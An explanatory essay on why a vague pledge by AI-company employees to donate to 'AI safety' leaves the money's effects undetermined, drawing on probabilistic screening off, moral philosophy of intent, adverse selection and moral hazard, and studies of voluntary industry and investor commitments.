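# Why a pledge to donate to AI safety does not fix what the money does

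## The pledge and the objection to it

A pledge to donate to AI safety is a promise to give part of one's income or wealth to fund work on reducing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. That work includes technical research, testing of AI systems, policy work and political advocacy. Anyone can make such a pledge, but it particularly appeals to people at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them believe the technology they work on could do enormous harm, and they earn enough to donate.

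The idea came up in the summer of 2026 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had suggested in a post that safety researchers at AI companies sign a pledge about their own work, beginning with a promise not to work on capabilities. Capabilities work is anything that makes AI systems able to do more, such as training a model that can only finish single lines of code to find and repair a fault in a large program.

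*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) set out another pledge, in which employees would agree to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months once enough colleagues at every leading company had signed. Like Gao's, this pledge concerns what people do at work. A commenter on Gao's post proposed a pledge that would apply to employees' pay without changing their work.

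The commenter modeled the pledge on two existing programs. Members of Giving What We Can promise a share of their income, usually a tenth, to charities they consider effective. FarmKind, a fundraising platform, invites people who eat meat to make up for it by giving to farm-animal charities. Employees of AI companies would similarly commit to offset part of their effect on capabilities by donating to "safety causes". Offsetting a harm means paying for something that cancels it elsewhere, as when an airline passenger pays for tree planting.

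There is a reasonable case for the pledge. By the commenter's rough estimate, the world spends about a thousand times as much on capabilities as on safety, so even a modest share of AI salaries would be a large sum for the safety field. An employee who intends to keep the job anyway can start giving at once, without waiting for colleagues or a change of company policy. People also accept comparable arrangements, such as the carbon offsets and government fees for noise or pollution that the commenter mentioned. The commenter acknowledged the difficulty of measuring how much safety a donation buys, and the risk of moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing tend to feel freer to do a bad one. The commenter treated the right percentage of salary as the open question and suggested figures from 1% to 200%. One reply guessed roughly 100%.

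Most of the critics objected to offsetting itself. One wrote that this kind of economic reasoning helps people avoid moral obligations, and asked readers to imagine a legal system that let people offset murder. Another held that no payment could make up for helping to create something that ends the world. A third pointed out that a person who works on safety inside an AI company and then donates to safety organisations has made the same bet twice, so if the bet is a bad one, the donation adds to the damage.

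Another commenter objected that a pledge to give some amount to safety causes "doesn't constrain the impact at all", because "high-level actions don't screen off intent or models", and also cited "adverse selection". The money could be "accelerating capabilities, increasing or decreasing alignability of systems, and so on". This objection would hold even if offsetting were morally unproblematic and every signer paid in full, because it concerns what the signer has promised. The signer has made a vague pledge, which is a promise to give some amount to a broadly named cause without naming recipients, setting tests or excluding anything.

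### Three claims in one reply

The reply is only a few lines long, and it packs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The first point is that a description of an act does not settle the act's effects. The reply to the offset proposal echoes the title of a short LessWrong post, *High-level actions don't screen off intent*. A high-level action is an act in summary, such as "Alice gave $1,000 for bed nets". One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, you learn nothing more about the outcome from the second. The post concerns Alice's motives. The reply added "models", meaning the donor's beliefs about how AI will develop and what would help, not AI models.

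Suppose two engineers at the same company each pledge a tenth of their pay to AI safety, and each gives $50,000. One expects dangerous systems in twenty years and pays for a doctoral student to study the mathematics of how agents make decisions. The other expects them in two years and pays for a campaign to pass a law before the next election. Both have kept the same pledge. Someone who knows only about the pledge can't tell which of these the money funded, and one may be worth far more than the other. A donation may achieve nothing if the engineer who made it is badly wrong about the timing.

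A vague pledge could also lead to adverse selection, the economic term for when an offer attracts mostly the worse cases because whoever makes it can't tell good from bad. If a health insurer charges everyone the same price, for example, people who know they are ill are more likely to buy than people who know they are well, so the insurer ends up with sicker customers than it planned for. A vague pledge is easiest to keep for an employee who mainly wants the reputation of having signed, because almost any gift with the right label will satisfy it. The problem can also arise among recipients. Once donors fund work called "safety", groups whose work has little to do with safety have a reason to adopt the word.

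The reply mentioned only adverse selection. Economists distinguish this from moral hazard, in which people behave worse after an agreement because nobody can observe their conduct. For example, a driver might buy theft insurance and then stop locking the car. Similarly, an employee might sign the pledge in good faith and then choose recipients carelessly, since no one checks. Both problems arise from what other people can't see, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Screening the people who sign would not make them more careful afterwards. Moral hazard also differs from the moral licensing that worried the original proposer, because licensing works through the donor's own conscience and could happen even if everyone could see what the donor did.

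The reply is weakest on this second claim. It describes the mechanism but gives no evidence about who would sign or who would ask for the money. The prediction is plausible but could still be wrong, because a pledge that costs a tenth of a salary might well put off people who only want the reputation.

The reply's last claim is that a donation can lead to faster capabilities and lower alignability, which a safety donor would pay to prevent. This is worse than a donation doing less good than the donor hoped. Alignability is how easy it is to make a kind of AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. For example, a system that works through problems in plain English is easier to check and correct than one that works in strings of numbers no person can read. If a research grant helps make the second design standard across the industry, it has made AI systems harder to align, whatever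 the grant's stated purpose.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, made the most sustained argument that this danger is more than a logical possibility. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, traced how researchers at three leading companies advanced capabilities under the heading of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He concluded that no widely used definition of "alignment research" still picks out work that is robustly good for the world. If he is right, a donor can't assume from the label that a donation will help rather than harm. But his history is mostly about research staff inside companies, with salaries and computing power that no charity could match. It shows that work called safety can speed AI up, but not how often donations to outside groups have done so.

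Readers had already challenged part of this argument in the comments on an earlier instalment, *What just happened?* (2026). One asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment. Another argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place. A third suggested that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, in which case a poor ratio between the two would not prove that anyone had made a mistake. Neither side can settle the dispute by counting papers or products, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ngo himself wrote that he was not confident that faster progress had been bad for the world.

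### Why the direction matters more than the percentage

A little arithmetic shows what the third claim does to the original proposal. Let *d* be the amount that an employee gives and *e* the average effect of each dollar, counted as positive when it reduces risk and negative when it adds to it. The effect of the donation is then

*E* = *d* × *e*.

The signer of a vague pledge commits to *d* and leaves *e* open. If *e* is positive but small, the remedy is to give more, and it makes sense to ask whether the pledge should be 10% of salary or 50%. If *e* is negative, going from 10% to 50% makes the harm five times as large. Donors therefore need to know the sign of *e* and have some idea of its size before they can look for the right percentage. The person who proposed the pledge saw part of this, and later in the exchange expressed interest in targeting safety money better as well as raising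 more of it.

Taken literally, though, "at all" is too strong, because a promise to give to safety causes does rule some things out. The signer can't spend the money on a house, or buy shares of a chip maker and call that a donation. Money given for safety is also far more likely to reach a safety research group than money given with no stated purpose, and a donor who thinks that most such groups do good work has reason to expect a good result. A narrower objection is defensible. The terms of the pledge exclude very few of the outcomes that a donor would want to exclude, and some of the outcomes they allow are harmful. This objection concerns the range of possible effects and leaves open whether the average effect is good. The commenter's own list included a rise in alignability, which most safety donors would welcome.

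A person can accept the objection and still believe that safety giving does good on average. If nine grants in ten reduce risk and the tenth adds to it, donors as a group might be doing a great deal of good, but the vague pledge would not help them tell the tenth grant from the others.

The commenter did not accuse donors of insincerity. The first claim includes intent, but it applies equally to sincere people with mistaken beliefs about AI. Even Ngo, who criticizes the field much more harshly, wrote that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any comparable community. Good intentions are common among the people likely to sign the pledge, but they don't help a donor predict which research will speed up AI.

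A different worry, also raised under Gao's post, is that people would break any such pledge. The commenter who raised it cited "the Turner affair", probably meaning the case of Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that he left after Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini AI for any lawful government purpose. Stricter enforcement would address this doubt, but it would not fix a pledge that people can fully keep while funding almost anything.

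How much this matters depends on what the pledge is for. Another participant in the exchange suggested that a pledge might stop a workplace from gradually treating bad practice as normal, show others that the signer is trustworthy, or make pressure from an employer easier to resist. This person thought an offset did none of these things, and that a signer who only wanted to do good by their own lights could do so without a pledge. That last point is incomplete, because people do use promises to hold themselves to plans they might otherwise drop. Still, donors know, or can find out, where their own money is going, so vague wording matters more to colleagues and critics who hear only that someone has signed and must rely on the words of the promise.

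Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 share offering. The founders have yet to decide who will receive the money, and the pledges do not legally bind them. Their pledge is also vaguer than the one on LessWrong, because it is to charity in general, and they could keep it in full without giving anything to AI safety.

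## Why the same donation can have different effects

The term "screen off" in the commenter's phrase "high-level actions don't screen off intent or models" comes from probability theory. Hans Reichenbach used it in *The Direction of Time* (1956) to explain why two events often occur together when neither causes the other. For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

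The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the formal definition. An event C screens off A from B if

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

where the upright bar means "given". Dividing both sides by P(B | C) produces a version that is easier to use:

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C).

B adds nothing once you know C. If the air pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely with a broken barometer whose mercury hasn't moved as with a working one.

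Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, applied the idea to expert opinion in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He began with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Yudkowsky thought expert opinion works similarly. It is evidence because experts tend to have seen good arguments, so a person who can follow the whole argument learns little more from the expert's credentials. He added that authority always keeps some weight, because a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument left out.

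For a donation, the corresponding equation is

P(outcome | act, intent, model) = P(outcome | act).

The commenter argued that "gave to safety causes" describes an act too loosely for anyone to ignore what the donor wanted and believed. Given only that description, the commenter thought, the donor's intent and beliefs still carry information about the result, including information that may suggest the result will be bad.

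Whether a donor's thinking helps predict a donation's effects depends on how precisely the donation is described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a detailed variable can screen off two events from each other when a coarser version of it does not. For example, once we know the exact air pressure, a barometer reading doesn't help us predict storms any better. If we know only that the pressure is below average, the reading still helps, because a very low one suggests that the pressure has fallen a long way. "Gave to safety causes" is coarse in the same way. A full description of the gift, with its recipient, date, amount and terms, might screen off most of what was in the donor's mind.

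### Apologies, bed nets and tournament rules

*High-level actions don't screen off intent*, the 2025 post that the commenter echoed, argues that it is mostly wrong to treat an action's effects as independent of the motive behind it. Its example of that view is Alice, whose $1,000 buys the same bed nets whether she cares about the people who get them or wants to impress her friends. The post then compares two people who apologize, one out of regret and the other to stop some annoying complaints. Both might say afterwards that they apologized politely, but their wording and facial expressions will differ in small ways that are hard for them to notice or control, and these can change how the apology goes.

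A charity can't see a donor's face in a bank transfer, and the author concedes that the opposing view is more plausible for donations made from a distance. But intent can still have an effect over time, because the people who run the charity may try to work out why Alice gave and adjust their work to attract more donors like her. They have a reason to measure the results if she wants to know whether the nets help, but to send her good news if she mainly wants to hear that she was right.

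A commenter on the post imagined two Alices who make identical donations to buy bed nets, one because a court ordered her to and the other because she is a committed effective altruist. Once the court order ends, only the second is likely to keep giving. According to the post, whatever led to an action also shapes what happens when circumstances change. This matters more for a pledge than for a single gift, because someone who pledges a tenth of their salary will be choosing recipients for years, while organizations open and close and the technology changes.

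The author also describes conditions under which intent stops mattering. If a tournament arbiter enforces a complete set of rules with perfect accuracy, the results will be the same even if the arbiter despises one player and admires another. A computer game that applies its own rules comes even closer to making intent irrelevant. The author calls these arrangements precious and fragile, because any gap in the rules, or any discretion in enforcing them, lets the arbiter's feelings affect the results again. Even a scowl might discourage a player from raising an objection.

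The post overstates this when it concludes that a small hole destroys the screening off. The equation does strictly fail as soon as intent makes any difference, but in practice a tiny difference matters much less than a large one. One reader of the post wrote that "all screens are leaky", and another thought that the importance of intent varied along a spectrum. It is more useful to ask how much discretion the rules leave. A good arbiter has very little, while the signer of a vague pledge has a great deal, because the only rule is that the money must go to something called safety.

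By itself, the post gives the objection only limited support. It contains examples but no measurements, and its author accepts that donations are the hard case. A charity's staff might well ignore the motives of someone who sends $1,000. The commenter who objected to the pledge made the argument much stronger by adding "models", because a donor's beliefs affect where the money goes.

### Good intentions and a mistaken model

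Suppose an engineer wants to reduce the danger from AI. She believes companies would hold back any system that failed a good safety test, so she pays a research group to write one and publish all the questions. The companies train their systems on the questions until the systems pass. Customers take the high scores as proof of safety, and products with the same faults reach the market sooner. Her donation increases the risk, even though she meant well and chose sensibly given what she believed. Real grants usually have more mixed effects than this invented one.

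A donor who only wants people to admire him can still fund a group that does excellent work if he copies the donations of the best-informed person in his office. For now, his motives make no difference to what the money does, because he is copying someone who chooses well. They could matter later, if the group publishes something that embarrasses his employer and supporting it stops being fashionable.

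If the sincere engineer finds out what the companies did with her test, she will want to stop paying for it, whereas a donor who gives for show has no particular reason to find out. Intent therefore affects how long a donor keeps a mistaken model of what the money does. But good intent can't replace a good model, because the engineer might not learn of her mistake until the damage is done, or ever.

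Other people can also check a donor's model more easily than her motive. She can write a page explaining when she expects dangerous systems to arrive, what she thinks would help and why she chose a particular group, and colleagues can look for errors. If they understand the full case for the grant, they have less need to know who is paying for it, much as Yudkowsky's reader has less need of the expert's credentials. If they know only that she signed a pledge, they have to rely on her reputation, even though a brilliant engineer may know very little about how companies respond to safety tests.

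### Two donors with $100,000 each

To see how much the effects of equal donations can differ, suppose Ruth and Owen each pledge $100,000 to AI safety. Suppose also that a helpful grant reduces risk by an amount worth $3 per dollar spent, a useless grant does nothing, and a harmful grant adds $2 worth of risk per dollar. These values and the shares of each donor's money in the table are made up for illustration.

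| Donor | Helpful (+3) | Useless (0) | Harmful (−2) | Average per dollar | Effect of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70% | 20% | 10% | +1.9 | +$190,000 |
| Owen | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.9 | −$90,000 |

Ruth's average is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.9. Owen's is 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.9. Both kept their promise in full, but their average results differ by $280,000, nearly three times what either of them gave.

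Imagine a colleague who knows only that someone has signed, and who thinks the signer is equally likely to be Ruth or Owen. For this colleague, the chance that any given dollar does harm is 35%. It falls to 10% if the signer turns out to be Ruth and rises to 60% if it is Owen. If the pledge screened off the donor's intent and model, the figure would stay at 35% in every case. (The even split is another assumption, and the mix of people who really sign might be better or worse.)

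Owen could be as sincere as the engineer with the safety test, but his results are worse than chance would produce if the three kinds of grant were equally common. A donor who picked at random would then average (3 + 0 − 2) ÷ 3, or about 0.33 per dollar. Owen can average −0.9 only if a belief steers him toward harmful grants or most of the grants on offer are harmful. Someone who finds both unlikely should expect real donors' results to differ by less than they do in this example. Even so, a pledge that allows results of both +1.9 and +0.3 leaves most of the donation's value undecided.

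Suppose instead that Ruth and Owen both promise their $100,000 to the same named research group, whose work is of the helpful kind. Each donation is now worth about $300,000, whatever they want or believe. The effects might still differ slightly because the group could respond to its donors, as in the bed-net example. Perhaps Ruth asks for evidence and Owen asks for flattering newsletters, so the group produces $3 of value from each of her dollars and only $2.80 from each of his. The gap is then $20,000, which means that naming the recipient has removed about 93% of the original difference.

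The reason is clear from the arithmetic. Leaving aside any influence the donor has on the recipient, the probability of an outcome is

P(outcome | act, intent, model) = Σ P(recipient | act, intent, model) × P(outcome | recipient),

where Σ means adding up over every recipient that the pledge allows. The donor's intent and model appear only in the first factor, which is the chance of choosing each recipient. When the pledge names one, that factor is 1 for the named group and 0 for all the others, no matter who the donor is.

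Naming the group makes the donation's effect more predictable but doesn't ensure that it is good. If the group did harmful work, Ruth and Owen would each give $200,000 to that work, and Ruth could no longer use her better judgment to avoid it.

The recipient's name is also of little use to people who know nothing about the group. If a colleague who has never heard of the group learns that Ruth picked it freely, the colleague should think it 70% likely that the group does helpful work, compared with 10% if Owen had picked it. The donor's identity is informative here for the same reason that an expert's credentials are informative to someone who hasn't heard the argument. Once the group is named, the colleague can investigate it, and the donor's identity matters less as the colleague learns more about what the group does.

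### Distant gifts and selfish bakers

The comments on the 2025 post include a good argument that donors' minds matter very little. Suppose Betty wants a girl to have a mentor, and she can volunteer for the mentoring program Big Sisters or give it money. If she volunteers, the girl's experience depends on Betty's choice of words, tone of voice, timing and hundreds of other small things, so anyone predicting how it would go would want to know what Betty is like and how she gets on with children. If she gives money, the girl still has a mentor, but those details depend on someone else. Betty's part then takes only a few bits of information to describe, because all she did was pay for one more mentor. Whether she felt kind or bitter when she donated hardly matters.

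The commenter is right about the payment, but the example begins after Betty has chosen Big Sisters, and a vague pledge leaves that choice open. A choice can take very few bits to describe and still have enormous consequences. Six yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one group out of 64, because there are 64 possible combinations of answers. Picking one of the three kinds of grant in Ruth and Owen's example takes fewer than two bits on average, and that choice determines where the effect falls between +3 and −2. The donor's beliefs about AI have already determined who the recipient is, even though most of the donor's personality never reaches that recipient.

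Another commenter alluded to Adam Smith's remark that we do not owe our dinner to the benevolence of the butcher or the baker. The baker sells bread to make money, and the customer gets bread without needing to ask about motives. Charity could perhaps work the same way, but the commenter doubted that people could set up such arrangements reliably on a large scale, and suggested working out in each case whether one was feasible and worthwhile.

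Selfish motives do little damage in a market where buyers can check the goods. Even a baker who cares nothing for customers has to bake well, because they eat the bread themselves and go elsewhere if it is stale. That kind of check looks hard to arrange for AI safety donations, because donors are paying for something that mostly benefits other people, and they may never learn whether it worked. When customers can't judge what they are buying, as when a baker mixes chalk into the flour, they have to depend on the baker's honesty or on a food inspector. A vague pledge doesn't provide for anyone to check, so the baker example helps the pledge's critics more than its defenders.

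### What a person's intent predicts

Moral philosophers disagree about whether intent can make an act wrong. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, separated the question of whether an act is permissible from what the person's reasons reveal about them. He thought that intent seldom settles whether an act is permissible. The blog post *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) illustrates his approach with a man who asks his neighbor to buy him some poison. Buying it seems fine if the man wants to kill rats, and wrong if the neighbor means to help him kill his wife. But it is also wrong if the neighbor has no bad intent and buys the poison without thinking, despite having good grounds to believe the man plans a murder. This is because of what the neighbor could expect the man to do with the poison. By the same reasoning, good intentions don't excuse a donor who funds a group despite strong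 evidence that its work will make AI more dangerous.

Scanlon accepted that intent sometimes matters. One reason is that what people intend affects what they are likely to do next. He called this the "predictive significance" of intent, and *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) discusses it. *Intention and (Im)permissibility* explains this by comparing two ways of bombing a target. When a general launches a missile, her private feelings about the enemy's civilians have no effect on where it lands. But pilots may have to respond to changing circumstances and choose between doing more military damage and killing more civilians. Their choice may depend on how they understood the mission when they set out, so there is good reason to select pilots with the right intentions.

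A donor who makes a single payment to a named group has no more decisions to make, but someone who signs a vague pledge makes nearly all the important choices afterwards. What the signer wants and believes will influence every one of them.

Intent can also matter because other people rely on it. Lillehammer describes a wealthy person who is generous to a relative only because the relative seems to care about the wealthy person's health. If the relative is after the inheritance, Scanlon would say that the wrong lies in taking advantage of the mistake. Similarly, colleagues at an AI company might trust an employee with safety decisions because signing the pledge seemed to show real concern. An employee who signed only for the reputation would be exploiting that trust, even if the money went to an excellent group. The donation itself could still be permissible, just as it is permissible for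 the tyrant imagined in Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts* to spare an innocent man from torture solely for good publicity.

Scanlon's general view remains controversial. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, compares two pilots who bomb the same military site and destroy the children's hospital next to it. One wants to destroy the site and sees the children's deaths as a side effect, while the other wants to kill the children to terrorize the enemy into surrender. McMahan criticizes the arguments for treating the two acts as equally permissible, though he thinks the traditional view, which condemns the second pilot for his intent, is probably now a minority position among moral philosophers. Lillehammer raises a smaller case against Scanlon. If someone reveals a friend's embarrassing failure purely to humiliate them, the intent seems part of what makes the act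 wrong.

The objection to the vague pledge concerns the effects of the money, so it doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. Philosophers on both sides can agree that intent helps predict what people will do when they have a free choice. McMahan also points out that both sides accept some special cases, such as a person who has promised to act only with a certain intention. An employee could promise to donate only out of concern about the risks of AI. Nobody else could tell whether the employee was keeping that promise, and the engineer who paid for the safety test would have kept it.

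## Who signs a vague pledge

The 35% chance of harm in Ruth and Owen's example depends on the assumption that a signer is equally likely to resemble either of them. But people choose whether to sign, and the pledge may be a better deal for one kind of donor than for the other.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this can go wrong, using second-hand cars. Someone who has owned a car for a while has a good idea of whether it is sound. Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are "lemons" (American slang for bad cars).

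The outcome can be even worse when quality varies by degrees. Put in dollars, Akerlof's mathematical example has cars worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and buyers who value each car at 50% more than its owner does. The average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so suppose trading opens at $1,500. Owners who value their cars at more than $1,500 won't sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale. Buyers notice and offer less, and more owners drop out.

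| Price | Best car still on sale (value to owner) | Average car on sale (value to owner) | What buyers will pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | $750 | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | $1,125 | $563 | $844 |
| $844 | $844 | $422 | $633 |

At any price *p*, the average car on sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. No cars sell, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

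Akerlof thought the same process explained why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. He cited a 1956 survey of 2,809 families in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. The drop fits his theory, though lower incomes in retirement could also explain some of it.

He also noted that when buyers judge by an average, the rewards for quality go mostly to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who supplied it. Likewise, if Ruth spends her evenings reading grant proposals, she improves the reputation of everyone who has signed the pledge, including Owen.

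### What a signature costs each donor

In Akerlof's car market, owners of good cars give up more than owners of bad cars when they sell at the common price. Ruth and Owen each give the same $100,000, so Akerlof's example doesn't imply that careful donors will stay away. To predict who signs, we need to compare what each person gains by signing with what they give up.

Michael Spence worked out how to make that comparison in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be. Spence showed that a qualification can tell them, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as good workers find it easier to complete. In his example one kind of worker is worth 2 to an employer and the other is worth 1. An amount of education *y* costs the better worker *y*/2 and the worse worker *y*. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached some level *y*\* and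 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. Only the better workers will bother if

*y*\*/2 < 1 < *y*\*,

which means that *y*\* must lie between 1 and 2. If the course is any shorter, everyone takes it, and if it is any longer, nobody does. A signal separates two types of people only when the reward for sending it exceeds the cost to the better type and falls short of the cost to the worse type.

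Nothing in a vague pledge produces this difference in cost. Colleagues who see only the signature give Ruth and Owen the same credit. The cost to each of them is the size of the gift, minus whatever they would have given anyway, plus the trouble of choosing recipients. Suppose the pledge is for $100,000, and Owen already planned to give $80,000 to a research group run by old friends, whose questions he finds fascinating. They call their work safety, so that gift counts, and signing costs him only another $20,000. Ruth planned to give $40,000, because she had found only that much worth funding. Signing would cost her another $60,000 and several weeks of searching. If the good opinion of colleagues is worth $30,000 to each of them, Owen signs and Ruth doesn't.

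Invented numbers can just as easily favor the pledge. If Ruth already gives $100,000 after years of study and Owen gives nothing, signing costs her nothing extra and costs him the full amount. The pledge costs least for people who would have funded work they like without it, and some of that work may be excellent. Whether selection is adverse is an empirical question, because it depends on which kind of donor was already giving.

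Raising the percentage wouldn't solve the problem. A promise of half one's salary would deter nearly everyone who doesn't care about AI risk, so colleagues could infer a good deal about a signer's commitment. But they could infer little about the signer's judgment, because a large donation is no harder to make carelessly than carefully. Requiring signers to publish their reasons for each gift would come closer to meeting Spence's condition, since Ruth has already worked hers out.

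The mix of signers has a large effect on the total. Ruth's money does +1.9 of good per dollar and Owen's does −0.9. If a share *s* of the pledged money comes from donors like Ruth, the average is

1.9*s* − 0.9(1 − *s*) = 2.8*s* − 0.9.

An even mix of signers gives an average of +0.5 per dollar. If four in five signers are like Owen and everyone gives the same amount, *s* is 0.2 and the average is −0.34. Each $1 million raised then does $340,000 of harm instead of $500,000 of good.

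The average is zero when *s* is about 0.32, so the total would still be slightly positive if donors like Owen supplied two-thirds of the money. If Owen picked grants at random, his average would be about +0.33, and no mix of the two kinds of donor would do harm overall. Adverse selection makes the pledge a net harm only if careless donors are common among the signers and choose worse than chance.

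### Careless before signing or afterwards

Bad results could have a different cause. Suppose the signers are an even mix, but Ruth stops reading proposals because she realizes she gets the same credit either way. Eventually 40% of her money goes to helpful grants, 30% to useless ones and 30% to harmful ones. Her average falls to +0.6, and the two signers' average falls from +0.5 to −0.15. This is moral hazard rather than adverse selection, because the same two people signed.

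A researcher would have to compare signers with similar people who didn't sign to tell the two problems apart, looking at how both groups gave before the pledge and how each group's giving changed afterward. No study has done this for AI safety pledges or measured selection into them in any other way. The available evidence comes from voluntary programs for companies and investors, where researchers have had something to measure.

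### Chemical companies that promised to improve

One of the most thorough studies concerns Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry's trade association created in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members of the association had to adopt the program's ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

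Like a vague pledge, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program left the most important choices to the companies that joined. It required them to keep reducing their waste and emissions but didn't specify by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices or by redesigning its factories. Companies assessed their own progress without any required outside check, and the industry association had never expelled a member for falling short.

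King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that American manufacturers must file with the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that figure.

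As adverse selection predicts, firms that polluted more than comparable firms were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. But large and well-known firms, and those that depended most on chemicals, also joined more often. These firms had the most to lose if the industry's reputation got worse. The program seems to have attracted both firms that wanted cover and firms with a real stake in its success. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing in or that clean ones were leaving, so the program did not unravel like Akerlof's car market.

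The evidence of moral hazard is weaker. Members reduced their emissions, relative to others in their branch, more slowly than non-members did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, though that estimate relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that membership hadn't sped up improvement.

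Even the finding about who joined has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms and so looked dirtier than they were. The program also ran workshops and shared good practice, which would be most useful to the firms with the most to learn. If the program had worked, attracting heavy polluters would have been a success. *Postcards from the Edge* (Berchicci and King, 2007), a review of research on business and the environment, describes Ann Terlaak's argument that a program can't easily both guide firms and signal their quality, because useful guidance attracts the worst firms. A vague pledge also fails to signal quality, and it doesn't teach careless donors anything.

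### Whether stricter programs attract better members

Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade-association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and Lenox and Nash suspected that the expulsions made the difference. That is plausible, but four programs in different industries differ in many other ways that could have affected who joined.

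Other cases that Berchicci and King review mostly show the same pattern. Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon found that members of a weakly enforced environmental program for American ski resorts performed worse than non-members, and that the gap remained five years after the program began. They also found that Costa Rican hotels with an environmental label did no better than hotels without one. By contrast, companies in the US government's 33/50 program, which promised to cut their emissions of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half, improved more than companies that stayed out.

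The ISO 14001 standard for environmental management requires a certificate from an outside auditor. Several studies found that companies with the certificate were improving faster or trying harder than others, but not that they were cleaner to begin with. So even an audited promise may be better evidence of effort than of results. King is an author of both the review and the Responsible Care study, so the review is less useful as an independent check on that study. The other evidence for the pattern comes from several research teams.

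AI safety donors would find it hard to copy the 33/50 program. A company can count the pounds of a chemical it releases, and its neighbors can agree that fewer are better. Nobody has a comparable unit for AI risk, so a donor can't promise to reduce it by a third and then show the figures.

### Investors and AI companies

Financial firms that sign the United Nations-supported Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) commit to considering environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner et al., 2022) compared the ESG ratings of signatories' and non-signatories' portfolios. Outside the United States, signatories had better ratings. American signatories had similar ratings to non-signatories at best, and worse ones if they had recently performed badly, served retail clients and signed late. American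 signatories also did not improve the ratings of companies after investing in them.

The text of the principles was the same everywhere, so the wording alone can't determine who signs. The authors attribute the American result partly to commercial motives, and their earlier work suggests that signing brought in business. In a summary, published by PRI, of a 2020 version of the study covering 2013 to 2017, they reported that American institutions attracted more money after signing, even into products with no ESG label. Clients were giving credit for the signature without checking the portfolio, as colleagues might with an AI safety pledge.

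In 2023 and 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google and Apple signed voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to advance "AI safety research", which is about as vague as a promise to fund safety causes. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, so signing was a poor guide to how a company behaved.

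The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies that found it easiest to sign were also the better performers, which is the opposite of adverse selection. But the researchers scored only companies that had signed, so their study can't show whether signatories were better or worse than other AI companies. They also counted only public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, and some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

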